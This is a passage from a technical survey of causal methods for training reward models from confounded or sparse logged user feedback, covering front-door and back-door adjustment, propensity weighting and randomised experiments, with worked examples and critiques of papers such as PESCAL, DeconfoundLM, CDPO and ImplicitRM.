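PESCAL, short for "pessimistic causal learning", searches for the best policy and uses lower bounds to do so. For a single decision, let Q(x, a′, m) be the average rating among logged cases with context x, action a′ and mediator m. The front-door formula for the value of action a is:

value(x, a) = Σ_m P(m | x, a) g(x, m), where g(x, m) = Σ_a′ P(a′ | x) Q(x, a′, m)

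The term g(x, m) is the adjusted rating for a given mediator value. It is the same for every candidate action, because a′ runs over all the actions users chose in the log. The candidate a appears only in P(m | x, a).

A rarely chosen action affects this calculation in two places. Its ratings are noisy, but they enter g with a weight equal to the action's share of the log. If 1% of users chose the action and its average rating is wrong by 20 percentage points, g changes by only 0.2 points. When the same action is the candidate, however, the noise in its estimated P(m | x, a) enters at full strength. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore put a lower bound on this probability and leave the rest alone. PESCAL chooses the action a that maximises:

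Σ_m (p̂(m | x, a) − Δ(x, a, m)) Σ_a′ p̂(a′ | x) Q̃(x, a′, m)

Here p̂ is an estimated probability, Δ is its margin of error, and Q̃ is the estimate of Q after a shift that makes it non-negative. With simple counts, the margin is:

Δ = 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / N)

where N is the number of logged cases with context x and action a. If p̂ is 0.7, Δ is about 0.23 for N = 15 and about 0.013 for N = 5,000.

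The compound-interest example from the previous section shows the effect. There, g was 0.45 for answers with a worked example and 0.55 for answers without one. Suppose the log contains 5,000 conversations in standard mode and only 15 in a new brief mode, and that an estimated 70% of answers in both modes lack a worked example. The plain front-door estimate is 0.52 for both. The penalised scores differ:

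Standard: (0.3 − 0.013) × 0.45 + (0.7 − 0.013) × 0.55 ≈ 0.51

Brief: (0.3 − 0.232) × 0.45 + (0.7 − 0.232) × 0.55 ≈ 0.29

PESCAL therefore stays with the standard mode, for which the log contains much more evidence.

Thumbs-up rates are never negative, so this example needed no shift. If Q were negative, subtracting Δ from the probability would raise the score, and the rule would favor rare actions because they are uncertain. PESCAL prevents this by subtracting the lowest estimated value of Q from every value. The size of the shift matters only because of the penalty. Without it, every action's score would change by the same amount, since the probabilities of the mediator values add up to 1. With the penalty, subtracting 0.3 from all ratings in the example would reduce the gap between the two modes from 0.22 to 0.09. The paper suggests subtracting the lowest value that Q could take, which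 is convenient but makes the penalty heavier than the lowest estimated value would.

The penalty is also larger than the uncertainty requires, because it lowers both the probability of a worked example and the probability of no worked example, even though the two must add up to 1. If the true share of brief answers without a worked example were 0.232 lower than estimated, the share with one would be 0.232 higher, and the value of the mode would fall only from 0.52 to about 0.50. The extra caution does little harm when the best action is common in the log, but it could stop a developer from adopting a good style that is rare there.

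The formula for Δ can also fail in the opposite direction. If all the logged cases of a rare action happen to have the same mediator value, p̂ is 1 and Δ is 0, so the action receives no penalty. A developer would need a different margin for such cases.

P(m | x, a) does not involve ratings, so a developer can estimate it from all the answers, including the great majority that nobody rated.

### From one decision to a sequence

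In a conversation, a response can affect later turns as well as its own rating. The state s is then the prompt and the earlier turns, and Q(s, a, m) becomes the expected total of present and future rewards, assuming the best policy from the next step on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Wang and colleagues first define a version without pessimism, called CAL (causal learning):

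1. Estimate P(a | s) and P(m | s, a) from the log.
2. Set the estimate Q̂ to zero everywhere.
3. For each logged step with reward r and next state s′, compute the target y = r + γ max_a Σ_m p̂(m | s′, a) Σ_a′ p̂(a′ | s′) Q̂(s′, a′, m).
4. Fit a new Q̂ that predicts y from the state, action and mediator of that step. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for example 20 times.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest front-door value.

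PESCAL changes only the last step, where it shifts Q̂ and subtracts Δ from the mediator probabilities. Earlier pessimistic methods lowered the estimate of Q itself in every round, which is difficult because each round's target contains the previous round's bound, and the bound has to hold in all states at once. PESCAL needs a margin for an ordinary conditional probability, and that margin only has to be reliable for each combination of state, action and mediator separately.

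With this simplification, the maximum in step 3 still uses estimates without a penalty, so noise that inflates an estimate can enter Q̂ before PESCAL applies the penalty. The paper mentions the option of using the lower bounds in that step too. The problem does not arise for a single decision, because there is no next state and the target is the rating.

### What the log has to cover

The paper's Theorem 2 bounds the expected loss of CAL, and Theorem 3 bounds that of PESCAL, both assuming that the front-door conditions hold. Wang and colleagues say that if the action also affects the reward directly, PESCAL will, with enough data, maximise only the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator.

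CAL's guarantee requires every action to occur with positive probability in every state, while PESCAL's requires this only of the best action. CAL's bound multiplies the errors in the mediator probabilities by the square root of one over the share of the rarest action. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 100. PESCAL's bound uses the share of the best action instead, so if the assistant took the best action in 40% of cases, the factor is about 1.6.

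Both theorems also require the log to cover the states that any policy might lead to. Earlier work on pessimism required coverage only of the states that the best policy reaches. Wang and colleagues consider the stronger condition reasonable when actions have weak effects, as in ride-hailing, where effects are typically between 0.5% and 2%. An assistant's answer can change the course of a conversation much more than that. The condition is harmless for a single decision, because the policy does not affect which prompts users send.

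Two details weaken the result for PESCAL. Theorem 3 includes the error of the initial Q̂ without bounding it. If Q̂ comes from CAL, the paper's bound on that error again depends on the rarest action, so the guarantee for sequences needs more than the weaker coverage condition. The theorem also includes a term for the probability that a margin fails. This probability must shrink to zero for the loss to vanish, but the recommended multiple of 1.96 keeps it at about 5% however much data the log contains.

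### A test with known answers

Wang and colleagues compared four algorithms on simulated data, where they could measure the true return of each learned policy. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) is a standard method for learning from logs, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a well-known pessimistic one. The four cover every combination of adjustment and pessimism:

| Algorithm | Adjusts for the hidden confounder | Pessimistic | Result as the log loses inferior actions |
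|---|---|---|---|
| FQI | No | No | Gets worse |
| CQL | No | Yes | Improves |
| CAL | Yes | No | Gets worse |
| PESCAL | Yes | Yes | Remains the best |

The full log contained 50,000 tuples, each recording a state, action, mediator, reward and next state. There were two states, three actions (−1, 0 and 1), two mediator values and a hidden confounder with two values. Action −1 was the best because it was the most likely to produce the favourable mediator value. To create poor coverage, the researchers deleted every case of the two inferior actions from part of the log. They exempted all the tuples from deletion in one version, half in another and only 15 in the third. They repeated each test with 100 random seeds.

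With the full log, CAL and PESCAL earned higher and less variable returns than FQI and CQL. As the researchers removed cases of the inferior actions, CAL and FQI got worse because the estimates for those actions became noisy. CQL improved because the remaining log consisted mostly of one action, so confounding was less able to distort comparisons and caution about the other actions was appropriate. PESCAL performed best with 15 and with half of the tuples untouched.

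The pattern supports the case for using both methods, but the simulation is a mild test of the adjustment. The probabilities given in the paper imply the following chances of a positive reward in one of the two states:

| Action | In the log | If imposed on every case |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 89% | 68% |
| 0 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 83% | 56% |

In the log, confounding makes the worst action look almost as good as the best and makes the middle one look terrible. The best action, −1, still ranks first, and the best action in the other state does too. A method that ignored confounding would therefore choose correctly if it had enough data and trained perfectly. Confounding halves the gap between the best and worst actions here, which makes it easier for a noisy learner to confuse them. A simulation in which the best action looked bad in the log would have been a stronger test.

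PESCAL also beat FQI and CQL in a version of the simulation without confounding. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the additional information in the mediator.

### Ride-hailing coupons

In the second test, a ride-hailing company must decide whether to offer a customer a 20% coupon. An automated policy makes most of these decisions, but staff intervene during storms, strikes and large events. The data do not record these events, which also affect whether people book rides, so they confound the coupon's effect. The automated policy creates the coverage problem because it nearly always takes the same action in the same situation.

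The mediator is the final discount on the ride. The platform calculates it from the coupon and any other promotions, so two customers with the same coupon can get different discounts, which provides the variation that front-door adjustment needs. Customers see the final discount but usually do not know which promotion produced it, so the coupon is unlikely to influence them in any other way. Shi and colleagues, who proposed this mediator, also argue that the other promotions do not depend on the unrecorded events once the coupon decision is known. This second claim is weaker, because staff might respond to a storm by withdrawing several promotions at once. The storm would then affect the discount other than through the coupon, and the method would fail.

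The experiment could not detect such a failure, because the data came from a simulator that Shi and colleagues had built to satisfy the front-door conditions. They had fitted it to real data from a ride-hailing company, with linear models for the rewards and changes in state. Wang and colleagues generated 100 sequences of 500 steps, again 50,000 tuples, and used the same four algorithms, three levels of coverage and 100 seeds.

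With the full log, CAL and PESCAL earned about 8% more than FQI and CQL. With less coverage, CAL and FQI did worse, while PESCAL kept a high return. When the researchers removed the confounding, all four algorithms performed about equally well on the full log, and the two pessimistic algorithms, PESCAL and CQL, did better on the reduced logs. We would expect these results if the adjustment corrects for confounding and the penalty protects against poor coverage. The 8% is an estimate of the gain in a market where the method's assumptions hold, and PESCAL was not used to give coupons to real customers.

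### Small sets of actions and mediators

Wang and colleagues restrict PESCAL to finite sets of actions and mediator values. This suits coupons, which are either offered or not, with a limited number of discounts. When the sets are large or continuous, they recommend grouping the values, because the rule subtracts a separate margin for every mediator value. If an action has N logged examples and k equally likely mediator values, its margins add up to 1.96 × √((k − 1) / N). With N = 5,000, the total is about 0.03 for two values and 0.88 for a thousand. With a thousand values, the penalty removes most of the score despite the thousands of examples. A developer who wanted to use the text of an answer as the mediator would have to reduce it to a few labels, such as whether it contains a worked example.

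The more recent *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) applies pessimism to a set of functions rather than subtracting a margin from each probability. Its algorithm collects all the statistically plausible functions linking the logged data to the causal effect, and chooses the policy whose worst value across that set is highest. Because the set constrains the estimates jointly, the algorithm does not have to add up a separate margin for each value of the mediator.

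## The case for adjusting for what the log records

A developer who distrusts every available mediator can instead use back-door adjustment, which requires a record of whatever affects both the response and the rating. Below, A is the response and Z is the set of recorded variables the developer adjusts for.

A provider's log can already hold the time, the mode, the kind of task, the earlier turns and the user's past conversations, and several known biases in logged feedback come from these variables. For example, differences between tasks biased Meta's thumbs-up models. A team can also take the variables one at a time, checking whether the weekday affects ratings and correcting for it if so. Adjusting for logged variables also allows A to be the full text of a response, which matters because a reward model has to score wording that nobody has used before. PESCAL, by contrast, needs small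 sets of actions and mediator values.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) gave an early statement of the underlying idea. They considered datasets that pair each text with a number measuring the reader's response, and argued that training a language model on such data is a causal problem because the model has to learn how the text affects the response.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and overlap

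Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a case where the confounder is known, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of annotators' comparisons between responses. Some annotators asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke unsafe answers and picked the more harmful response, and the dataset counts the other response as preferred. An annotator's objective therefore affected both the prompt and the choice of response.

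In the experiment, a parameter ρ sets how closely the user's objective follows the type of prompt. At ρ = 1 they always match, so users judge every ordinary request by helpfulness and every provocative one by harmlessness. Lower values add mismatches, such as a user who judges an ordinary request by harmlessness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three reward models. The base model was a single network. The multihead model had a shared internal representation of the text and a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a second network that predicts the objective from the shared representation, and training adjusted the representation to make those predictions less accurate. This training should stop the model from using the type of prompt as a stand-in for what the user wants.

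At ρ = 1, accuracy on inconsistent cases was below 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as ρ fell. The failure at ρ = 1 came from a lack of overlap, not a missing variable, since the researchers had given the models the user's objective. The training data contained no user who judged an ordinary request by harmlessness, so the models had no examples from which to learn such a user's judgments. This doesn't matter if only the usual combinations of prompt and objective occur in deployment, but a developer can't count on that.

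The experiment was generous to adjustment in one way. A deployment log has no column for the user's objective.

### Mondays, headlines and popular teams

Some confounders are much easier to record. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions and page views show the same pattern, which suggests that the cause is traffic and not better writing.

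In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) used this pattern to test how a language model reacts to a confounded score. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small model on the result. After ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates the answers, 13.7% of the model's own answers contained "Happy", close to the expected one in seven. He then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly, without a reward model, to favour the preferred response in each pair, in this case the one with the higher score. The share with "Happy" rose to 21.2%.

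Monday answers had won only 52% of the pairs that contained exactly one of them (958 of 1,845), so a slight preference in the data led to a large change in behaviour. Some of the rise may come from DPO itself, because there was no comparison run in which the greeting marked a day with average scores.

Loghmani also found that confounded data can still be useful. The news site Upworthy had run thousands of randomised tests of alternative headlines. He kept one headline from each test, as if the site had never run the experiment, and trained a model to predict its click rate. On held-out tests, the model ranked pairs of headlines with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the randomised pairs scored 0.82. The first model had only about a quarter as many headlines to learn from, so the gap overstates the damage from confounding.

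Both models had a penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from fitting every pattern in its data. For the model trained on logged headlines, a penalty of 18,000 worked best on logged validation data, but 50,000 worked best on the randomised tests. The lighter penalty let the model keep more of the month-to-month swings in traffic. A developer with only the log to tune on would choose the lighter penalty and not detect this problem.

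Loghmani's own remedy, DeconfoundLM, subtracts the effect of known confounders before training. It assumes that a rating has separate parts:

R = g(A, X) + h(Z) + noise

Here g is the effect of the text in its context and h is the contribution of the confounders. The developer estimates h and trains the reward model on R − h(Z). For example, Airbnb listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on raw bookings could learn to put the word in the title of a luxury villa, while one trained on bookings minus the effect of price should not.

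Estimating h is difficult when the confounder is correlated with features of the text. Loghmani uses an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder and has no other connection with the outcome. For example, if a change in local taxes affected bookings only through the price of a listing, the resulting change in bookings would show the effect of price.

He tested the method on sports headlines with invented engagement scores. The true quality of a headline was its sentiment s, and the score also rose with the popularity p of the team it mentioned:

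score = s + 0.1p + noise

In one version, popularity depended on the team's region, with East Coast teams the most popular, and had no built-in link to sentiment. In the other, it also fell steeply with sentiment, by 10.5s, to imitate sad events that draw a crowd. Substituting this into the formula shows how badly it distorts the data:

score = s + 0.1(region − 10.5s) + noise = −0.05s + 0.1 × region + noise

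A cheerful headline now scores slightly lower than a gloomy one, although the assumed effect of sentiment is still +1. The table gives the average sentiment of 3,000 headlines written by models after reinforcement learning, compared with an average of 0.48 before it.

| Signal for the reward model | Popularity separate from sentiment | Popularity entangled with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
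| Raw score | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Raw score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Score minus estimated effect of popularity | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Training on the raw score also nearly doubled the number of headlines that mentioned East Coast teams, from 613 to 1,190 in the first version and 1,119 in the second. With DeconfoundLM the number fell to 531 and 490.

The third row shows that recording a confounder is not enough. Many teams would first try giving the model the confounder as an input, but this barely helped in the entangled version. The two effects nearly cancel there, so the network has to learn both very accurately to separate them.

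In the entangled version, the right adjustment also depends on the causal story. Loghmani treats popularity as a confounder because the sad event comes first and causes both the gloomy headline and the crowd. If the gloomy headlines attracted the crowd instead, popularity would be a mediator, the total effect of sentiment would be −0.05, and subtracting the popularity term would remove most of what the developer wanted to measure. The same numbers fit both stories. Loghmani acknowledges a similar doubt about the Upworthy data, where click rates may have changed from month to month partly because the editors changed, and different editors write different headlines.

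The separation into g and h is a further restriction. In the example of medical experts, technical writing raised approval by 20 points among experts and lowered it by 40 among everyone else, so subtracting a fixed amount for expertise cannot represent both effects.

### Averaging over recorded contexts

Back-door adjustment itself has no trouble with such interactions, since it estimates the verdict separately for each value of Z and then averages. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply it to pairs of responses y and y′:

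P(y beats y′ | do(x, y, y′)) = Σ P(y beats y′ | x, y, y′, z) P(z), summed over the values z

Ordinary training on the pairs instead weights each z by P(z | x, y, y′), how common that context is among cases with this prompt and these responses. The method, CDPO, inserts a description of z into the prompt and averages the DPO loss over several values of z.

The researchers used two datasets in which Z is on record. In HH-RLHF it is the annotator's mode, helpful or harmless. In SHP, which has about 385,000 comparisons inferred from votes on Reddit, it is the forum, one of 18. Norms differ between forums, so the forum affects the question, the answers and the votes. They trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and measured how often each scored the preferred response above the other:

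| Model | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, CDPO | SHP, DPO | SHP, CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 64.5% |

A larger language model also judged the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the data. CDPO won more often than both DPO and its variant β-DPO in five of the six settings. In the sixth, the largest model on HH-RLHF, CDPO won 57.5% of the time, behind DPO with 58.2% and β-DPO with 59.9%.

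These results are weaker evidence for causal adjustment than they appear. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, the gains over DPO are between 2 and 15 pairs, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 points. The test pairs also come from the same sources as the training pairs and have the same confounding. An ideal predictor of those verdicts would exploit the confounding, because ordinary requests in the test data also come from annotators who want help. Higher accuracy on these pairs is therefore evidence of better prediction, but only weak evidence about causal effects. The inconsistent cases of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar are a better test.

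The algorithm is also flawed. The formula requires verdicts from annotators who had objective z, but the published algorithm attaches sampled values of z to every pair and keeps the original verdict. A comparison from the harmless mode then also counts as a verdict on helpfulness. Attaching the true value of z would be correct but would run into the overlap problem again, because annotators in HH-RLHF wrote prompts that suited their mode, which puts that dataset close to ρ = 1.

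### Users who never react

Even if nothing confounds the response and the rating, a log can still be biased, because most users never rate anything and those who do may differ from the rest. The standard correction, inverse-propensity weighting, gives more weight to ratings that were less likely to occur.

Suppose an assistant uses the same style in 1,000 coding conversations and 1,000 casual ones. 80% of the coding users and 40% of the casual users like it, so the true approval rate is 60%. But 10% of coding users leave a rating, and only 2% of casual users do. The log has 100 ratings from coding conversations, 80 of them positive, and 20 from casual conversations, 8 positive. The raw approval rate is 88 out of 120, or 73%.

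Each coding rating stands for 10 users and each casual rating for 50. With these weights the estimate is

(80 × 10 + 8 × 50) / 2,000 = 60%

which is correct. In general, let O be 1 if the user leaves a rating and 0 otherwise, and let e = P(O=1 | X, A) be the propensity to rate. Then

E[O × R / e] = E[e × E(R | X, A) / e] = E[R]

The first step assumes that, for a given prompt and response, users who leave a rating have the same opinions as users who don't. It also requires every e to be above zero. When e is tiny, the weights become huge. If one user in a thousand reacts, a single misclick is counted a thousand times. Weights can also correct for the choice of response. In the example of medical experts, dividing by the 80% and 20% chances of receiving a technical response gives the correct 50%. The causal preference optimisation of Lin and colleagues uses weights like these, and Le and colleagues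 criticise it for high variance.

The assumption about opinions is the weak point. Suppose 12% of the satisfied coding users leave a rating and 2% of the dissatisfied ones do. The log then has 96 positive ratings and 4 negative ones. The propensity is still 10%, so the weights don't change, but the estimated approval among coding users is 96% instead of the true 80%. Nothing in the log distinguishes this from a case in which 96% of them are satisfied.

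Two methods from 2026 address this problem. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues observe that users tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about, and they weight each example by the inverse of its propensity, as above. This works only to the extent that the strength of feeling depends on the prompt and the response, which the log contains, rather than on the individual user.

CausalRM also allows for ratings that don't match what the user thought, by building a model of such errors into its loss function. In a simple case, 10% of users press the wrong button whatever their opinion, and a share p are satisfied. The observed share of positive ratings is then q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.1) / 0.8. If 74% of ratings are positive, 80% of users were satisfied. Wang and colleagues report that assistants trained with the resulting reward models gained 49.2% on WildGuardMix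 and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests. These tests measure the finished assistant, so they are indirect evidence about the estimated ratings.

ImplicitRM, the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, is for signals such as copying a response, where there is no negative reaction at all. A copy requires that the user liked the response, with probability p, and was inclined to act, with probability t. The user may be satisfied or not, and active or passive, which makes four groups, and only satisfied, active users copy. If a user did not copy, the probability that they liked the response anyway is

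p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose 80% of users like a response. If it comes up in casual conversation, where perhaps 10% of users are inclined to copy anything, there is a 78% chance that a user who didn't copy it still liked it. If it answers a factual question, where perhaps 90% are inclined to copy, the chance is 29%. Treating a missing copy as a dislike is therefore a serious mistake in casual conversation and a smaller one for factual questions. ImplicitRM estimates p and t with two small networks, uses them to assign each uncopied response to the groups by probability, retrains the networks on those assignments and repeats.

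The paper's proof that this is unbiased assumes that the group probabilities are correct. The log can't guarantee that, because it records only how often users copy, which is the product pt. A response that 80% of users like and 10% would act on produces the same data as one that 10% like and 80% would act on. The two loss functions are also the same except that p and t trade places, so exchanging their roles fits the log equally well. The information needed to distinguish liking from acting has to come from elsewhere, for example from the underlying pretrained model, which in the main tests was an existing reward model.

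The feedback in those tests was simulated. The researchers took three datasets with explicit labels, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, reduced each label to positive or negative, and then hid some of the positives at random according to an invented propensity. The test labels remained complete. They compared ImplicitRM with 15 alternatives, including plain propensity weighting and a naive model that treats every missing reaction as a dislike. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each model explains:

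| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best alternative | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting alone did little because it still counted missing reactions as dislikes. ImplicitRM was best on this measure on all three datasets, though on two of them another method had a smaller average absolute error. Removing either of its two corrections lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF to between 0.65 and 0.68. A 7-billion-parameter assistant trained against the ImplicitRM reward model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, compared with 0.84 for one trained against the naive model.

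The researchers also varied the share of satisfied users who react, from 10% to 90%. The advantage over the naive model on UltraFeedback was largest at 10%, which is encouraging. But hearts appear on about 0.1% of Meta's responses, far below anything in the simulation. Real logs also lack the true labels needed to check the result.

Both methods also leave confounding by hidden intent uncorrected. They estimate what silent users would have said about the responses they received, but those users' intent may still have affected which responses they received.

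### Measuring the user and the reason

If the problem is an unrecorded variable, a developer can record it or infer it from behaviour. *Users as Annotators* (2025) infers how attentive users are. Some chat services show a user two responses and ask which is better. When one comes from a stronger model, attentive users should prefer it more often than not, while careless users choose at random. Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 80% of the time. An attentive user is then about seven times as likely as a careless one to pick it in exactly 8 of 10 comparisons. A developer can give more weight to the choices of users with such records.

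The inference works because attentiveness persists from one comparison to the next, so evidence accumulates. Expertise may persist in the same way, but a user's purpose often changes with each conversation, which leaves little evidence to infer it from.

Asking for reasons is more direct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In their main test, a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always has the same colour in a given task, for example red when the robot must pick it up. A reward model can therefore predict every training preference from colour alone, but a model that does so fails when the colours are swapped.

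Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". One network turns the robot's movement into a vector φ, and a language model turns the reason into a vector ψ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is the sum of a contribution from each part. Training requires the first contribution to explain the user's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in the second contribution between the two movements.

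Hwang and colleagues trained models on picking and placing together and then swapped the colours. The stricter version of ReCouPLe ranked 82% of the picking comparisons correctly, against 60% for a model trained on the same comparisons without reasons. A simpler method that used the reasons as an extra training signal reached 62%, so most of the gain came from the way ReCouPLe uses them. When the models worked from camera images and trained on picking and pushing, the model without reasons got 17% right, so it was following colour, while ReCouPLe got 71%. With four training tasks, the figures were 53% and 96%. But in the four-task version without images, ReCouPLe did worse on pulling, at 86% against 91%.

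Not every comparison needs a reason. A model trained with only a quarter of the reasons still picked correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for one trained only to pick, without reasons. For an assistant, this suggests asking a fraction of users why they gave a thumbs-down.

The robot experiments make that look easier than it would be, because a program wrote the reasons and they were always true. Hwang and colleagues note that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. The researchers also decided which quarter of the comparisons had reasons, whereas real users would decide for themselves whether to explain a rating, so those who did would be a selected group, as raters are. And a reason identifies the feature that the user liked, but doesn't necessarily reveal the purpose that led the user to the assistant and shaped the response.

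### When the record is incomplete

Adjusting for an imperfect record of a confounder removes only part of the bias, and that part can be small. In the earlier example of the medical experts, the raw thumbs-up rate for technical responses was 68%, the true rate was 50%, and plain responses got 60%. A classifier might guess from each user's history whether they are an expert. If it is right 90% of the time for both groups, adjusting for its guess gives technical responses a rate of 58%. The developer would then correctly prefer plain writing, but by less than 2 points when the true difference is 10. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the adjusted rate is 63%, and the developer would still choose the wrong style.

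The error remains because each group the classifier produces still mixes experts with ordinary users. Among users it labels ordinary, the experts it missed are overrepresented in the group that received a technical response.

It is an empirical question whether a real prompt reveals enough about its author to avoid this problem, but researchers who favour adjustment acknowledge that it can correct only for confounders that are recorded or can be inferred. Loghmani assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both text and outcome, and calls completely removing confounding from text an open challenge. Le and colleagues assume that they have observed every confounder, warn that the correction may otherwise be incomplete, and name front-door adjustment as a possible extension for hidden confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions during data collection, because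 adjustment cannot correct for a confounder that is neither recorded in the log nor inferable from it.

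## The case for randomised data

Front-door adjustment requires a mediator free of hidden confounding, and back-door adjustment requires a record of every confounder. Researchers cannot confirm either condition from a log. Randomisation replaces these assumptions because if chance decides which response a user gets, the user's intent cannot have affected the choice.

In the earlier example of medical experts, technical responses wrongly look better than plain ones in the log, however many ratings it contains. A company that assigned the two styles at random would need only about 400 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the true 10-point advantage of plain responses.

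### Three sources of data

Jin and Syrgkanis study services where users choose among several language models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly. A difficult codebase may affect both which assistant a programmer uses and whether the assistant's code works. The action A is the choice of model, the mediator M is the response that model writes, and R is the rating.

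Their design combines three sources:

- A large log contains ratings of responses from models that users chose for themselves.
- A small experiment assigns models at random and collects ratings.
- A simulator runs each model again on stored prompts, to find out what it writes.

Let s(x, m) be the average rating in the experiment for response m to prompt x. The main theorem gives the value of model a for prompt x:

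E[R | do(A=a), X=x] = the average of s(x, M) over responses M that the simulator draws from model a

It rests on five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. The simulator produces responses with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and all of them could also occur in the experiment.
3. Users with the same intent rate the same response alike in the log, in the experiment and after deployment, whichever model wrote it.
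4. Once the prompt and the model are fixed, intent does not affect the response.
5. The experiment's prompts come from the population that the company cares about. Only averages over all prompts need this.

The proof starts from assumption 1, which makes intent independent of the model. Assumption 4 extends this to the response, so the users who got a particular response in the experiment have the same mix of intents as everyone who sent that prompt. Assumption 3 lets their ratings stand for ratings after deployment, and assumption 2 gives the probability of each response.

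The log cannot supply s(x, m) in the same way, as an invented example shows. Half of the users prefer short summaries and half prefer long ones. Model S writes a short summary 90% of the time, and model L does so 10% of the time. In the log, 90% of users choose the model that suits them.

| | Approval, users who prefer short | Approval, users who prefer long | Approval in the experiment | Approval in the log |
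|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 80% | 30% | 55% | 71% |
| Long summary | 50% | 70% | 60% | 66% |

Short summaries do better in the log because 82% of them went to users who prefer short summaries. With the experiment's scores, model S has a value of 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 60% = 55.5%, and model L has a value of 59.5%. The raw approval rates in the log are 73% for S and 65% for L, which puts the models in the wrong order.

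The function s(x, m) is itself a reward model, trained on ratings that self-selection has not distorted.

For models in the experiment, random assignment is enough for identification, since the company could compare their average ratings, although Jin and Syrgkanis say that the simulator is also required. The simulator helps by letting ratings of one model's responses inform estimates for other models that write similar ones. The theorem covers only models in the experiment, but the same argument would extend to a new model whose responses resemble those already rated.

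Assumption 4 limits the framework to single exchanges. In a longer conversation, users' intent affects what they say next and so affects later responses.

### What the log adds

Once the experiment has removed the bias, the log can still reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating s(x, m), all linear models of text features. The main test used 48 news articles and 20 summarising systems, with one stored summary of each article from each system. A language model had scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user weighted these scores differently.

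The researchers simulated both the log and the experiment by sampling from the stored summaries. Each method then recommended a system for each new article. A method's regret is its average shortfall in rating compared with the best system. The table covers 48 combinations of sample size, strength of confounding and type of reward.

| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
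|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling (CVCI) | Trains the reward model jointly | Trains it jointly and sets the log's weight | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | Trains the reward model | None | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | None | Trains the reward model | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded correction | Trains a first version | Corrects it | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Pooled correction | Trains a first version and helps to correct it | Helps to correct it and sets the log's weight | 4.40 | 24.0% |
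| Representation | Learns a compact description of responses | Trains the reward model on that description | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The log alone ranked slightly above the experiment alone, which counts against randomisation. But the log had 2,000 or 20,000 ratings while the experiment had only 20 or 200, and in a sixth of the combinations intent did not affect the choice of system. With the simpler of two reward definitions, 200 randomised ratings gave a regret of 0.012, about the same as 20,000 logged ones. With the other definition, which gave the user types more sharply different tastes and rewarded only near-perfect summaries, average regret was 0.038 for the experiment alone, 0.042 for pooling and 0.048 for the log alone.

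Many of these gaps are no larger than the noise. With 20 ratings, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.017 in one set of runs and 0.014 in another. The two sets differed only in the size of the log, which this method does not use, so the difference in regret must be due to chance.

In a second version of the test, a known formula generated the ratings. With 20,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, pooling them did best at all six levels of confounding. With 100 randomised ratings, using the randomised ratings alone did best at five of the six. The results also imply that, under strong confounding, the log-only method did slightly worse with 20,000 ratings than with 2,000.

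The coding test used stored fixes for real software issues, with 2,000 logged ratings and 100 randomised ones. The reward combined whether a fix worked with measures such as its size and focus. The representation method, which did worst on summaries, was among the best here when the reward gave little weight to whether the fix worked. Its compact description captured size and focus but contained little information about success, so log-based methods overtook it once the weight on success passed about 0.25. In 20 of the 25 settings, the top two methods were within 0.0015 of each other. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that choosing among the methods in deployment would still require a live randomised trial.

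### Texts assigned to readers at random

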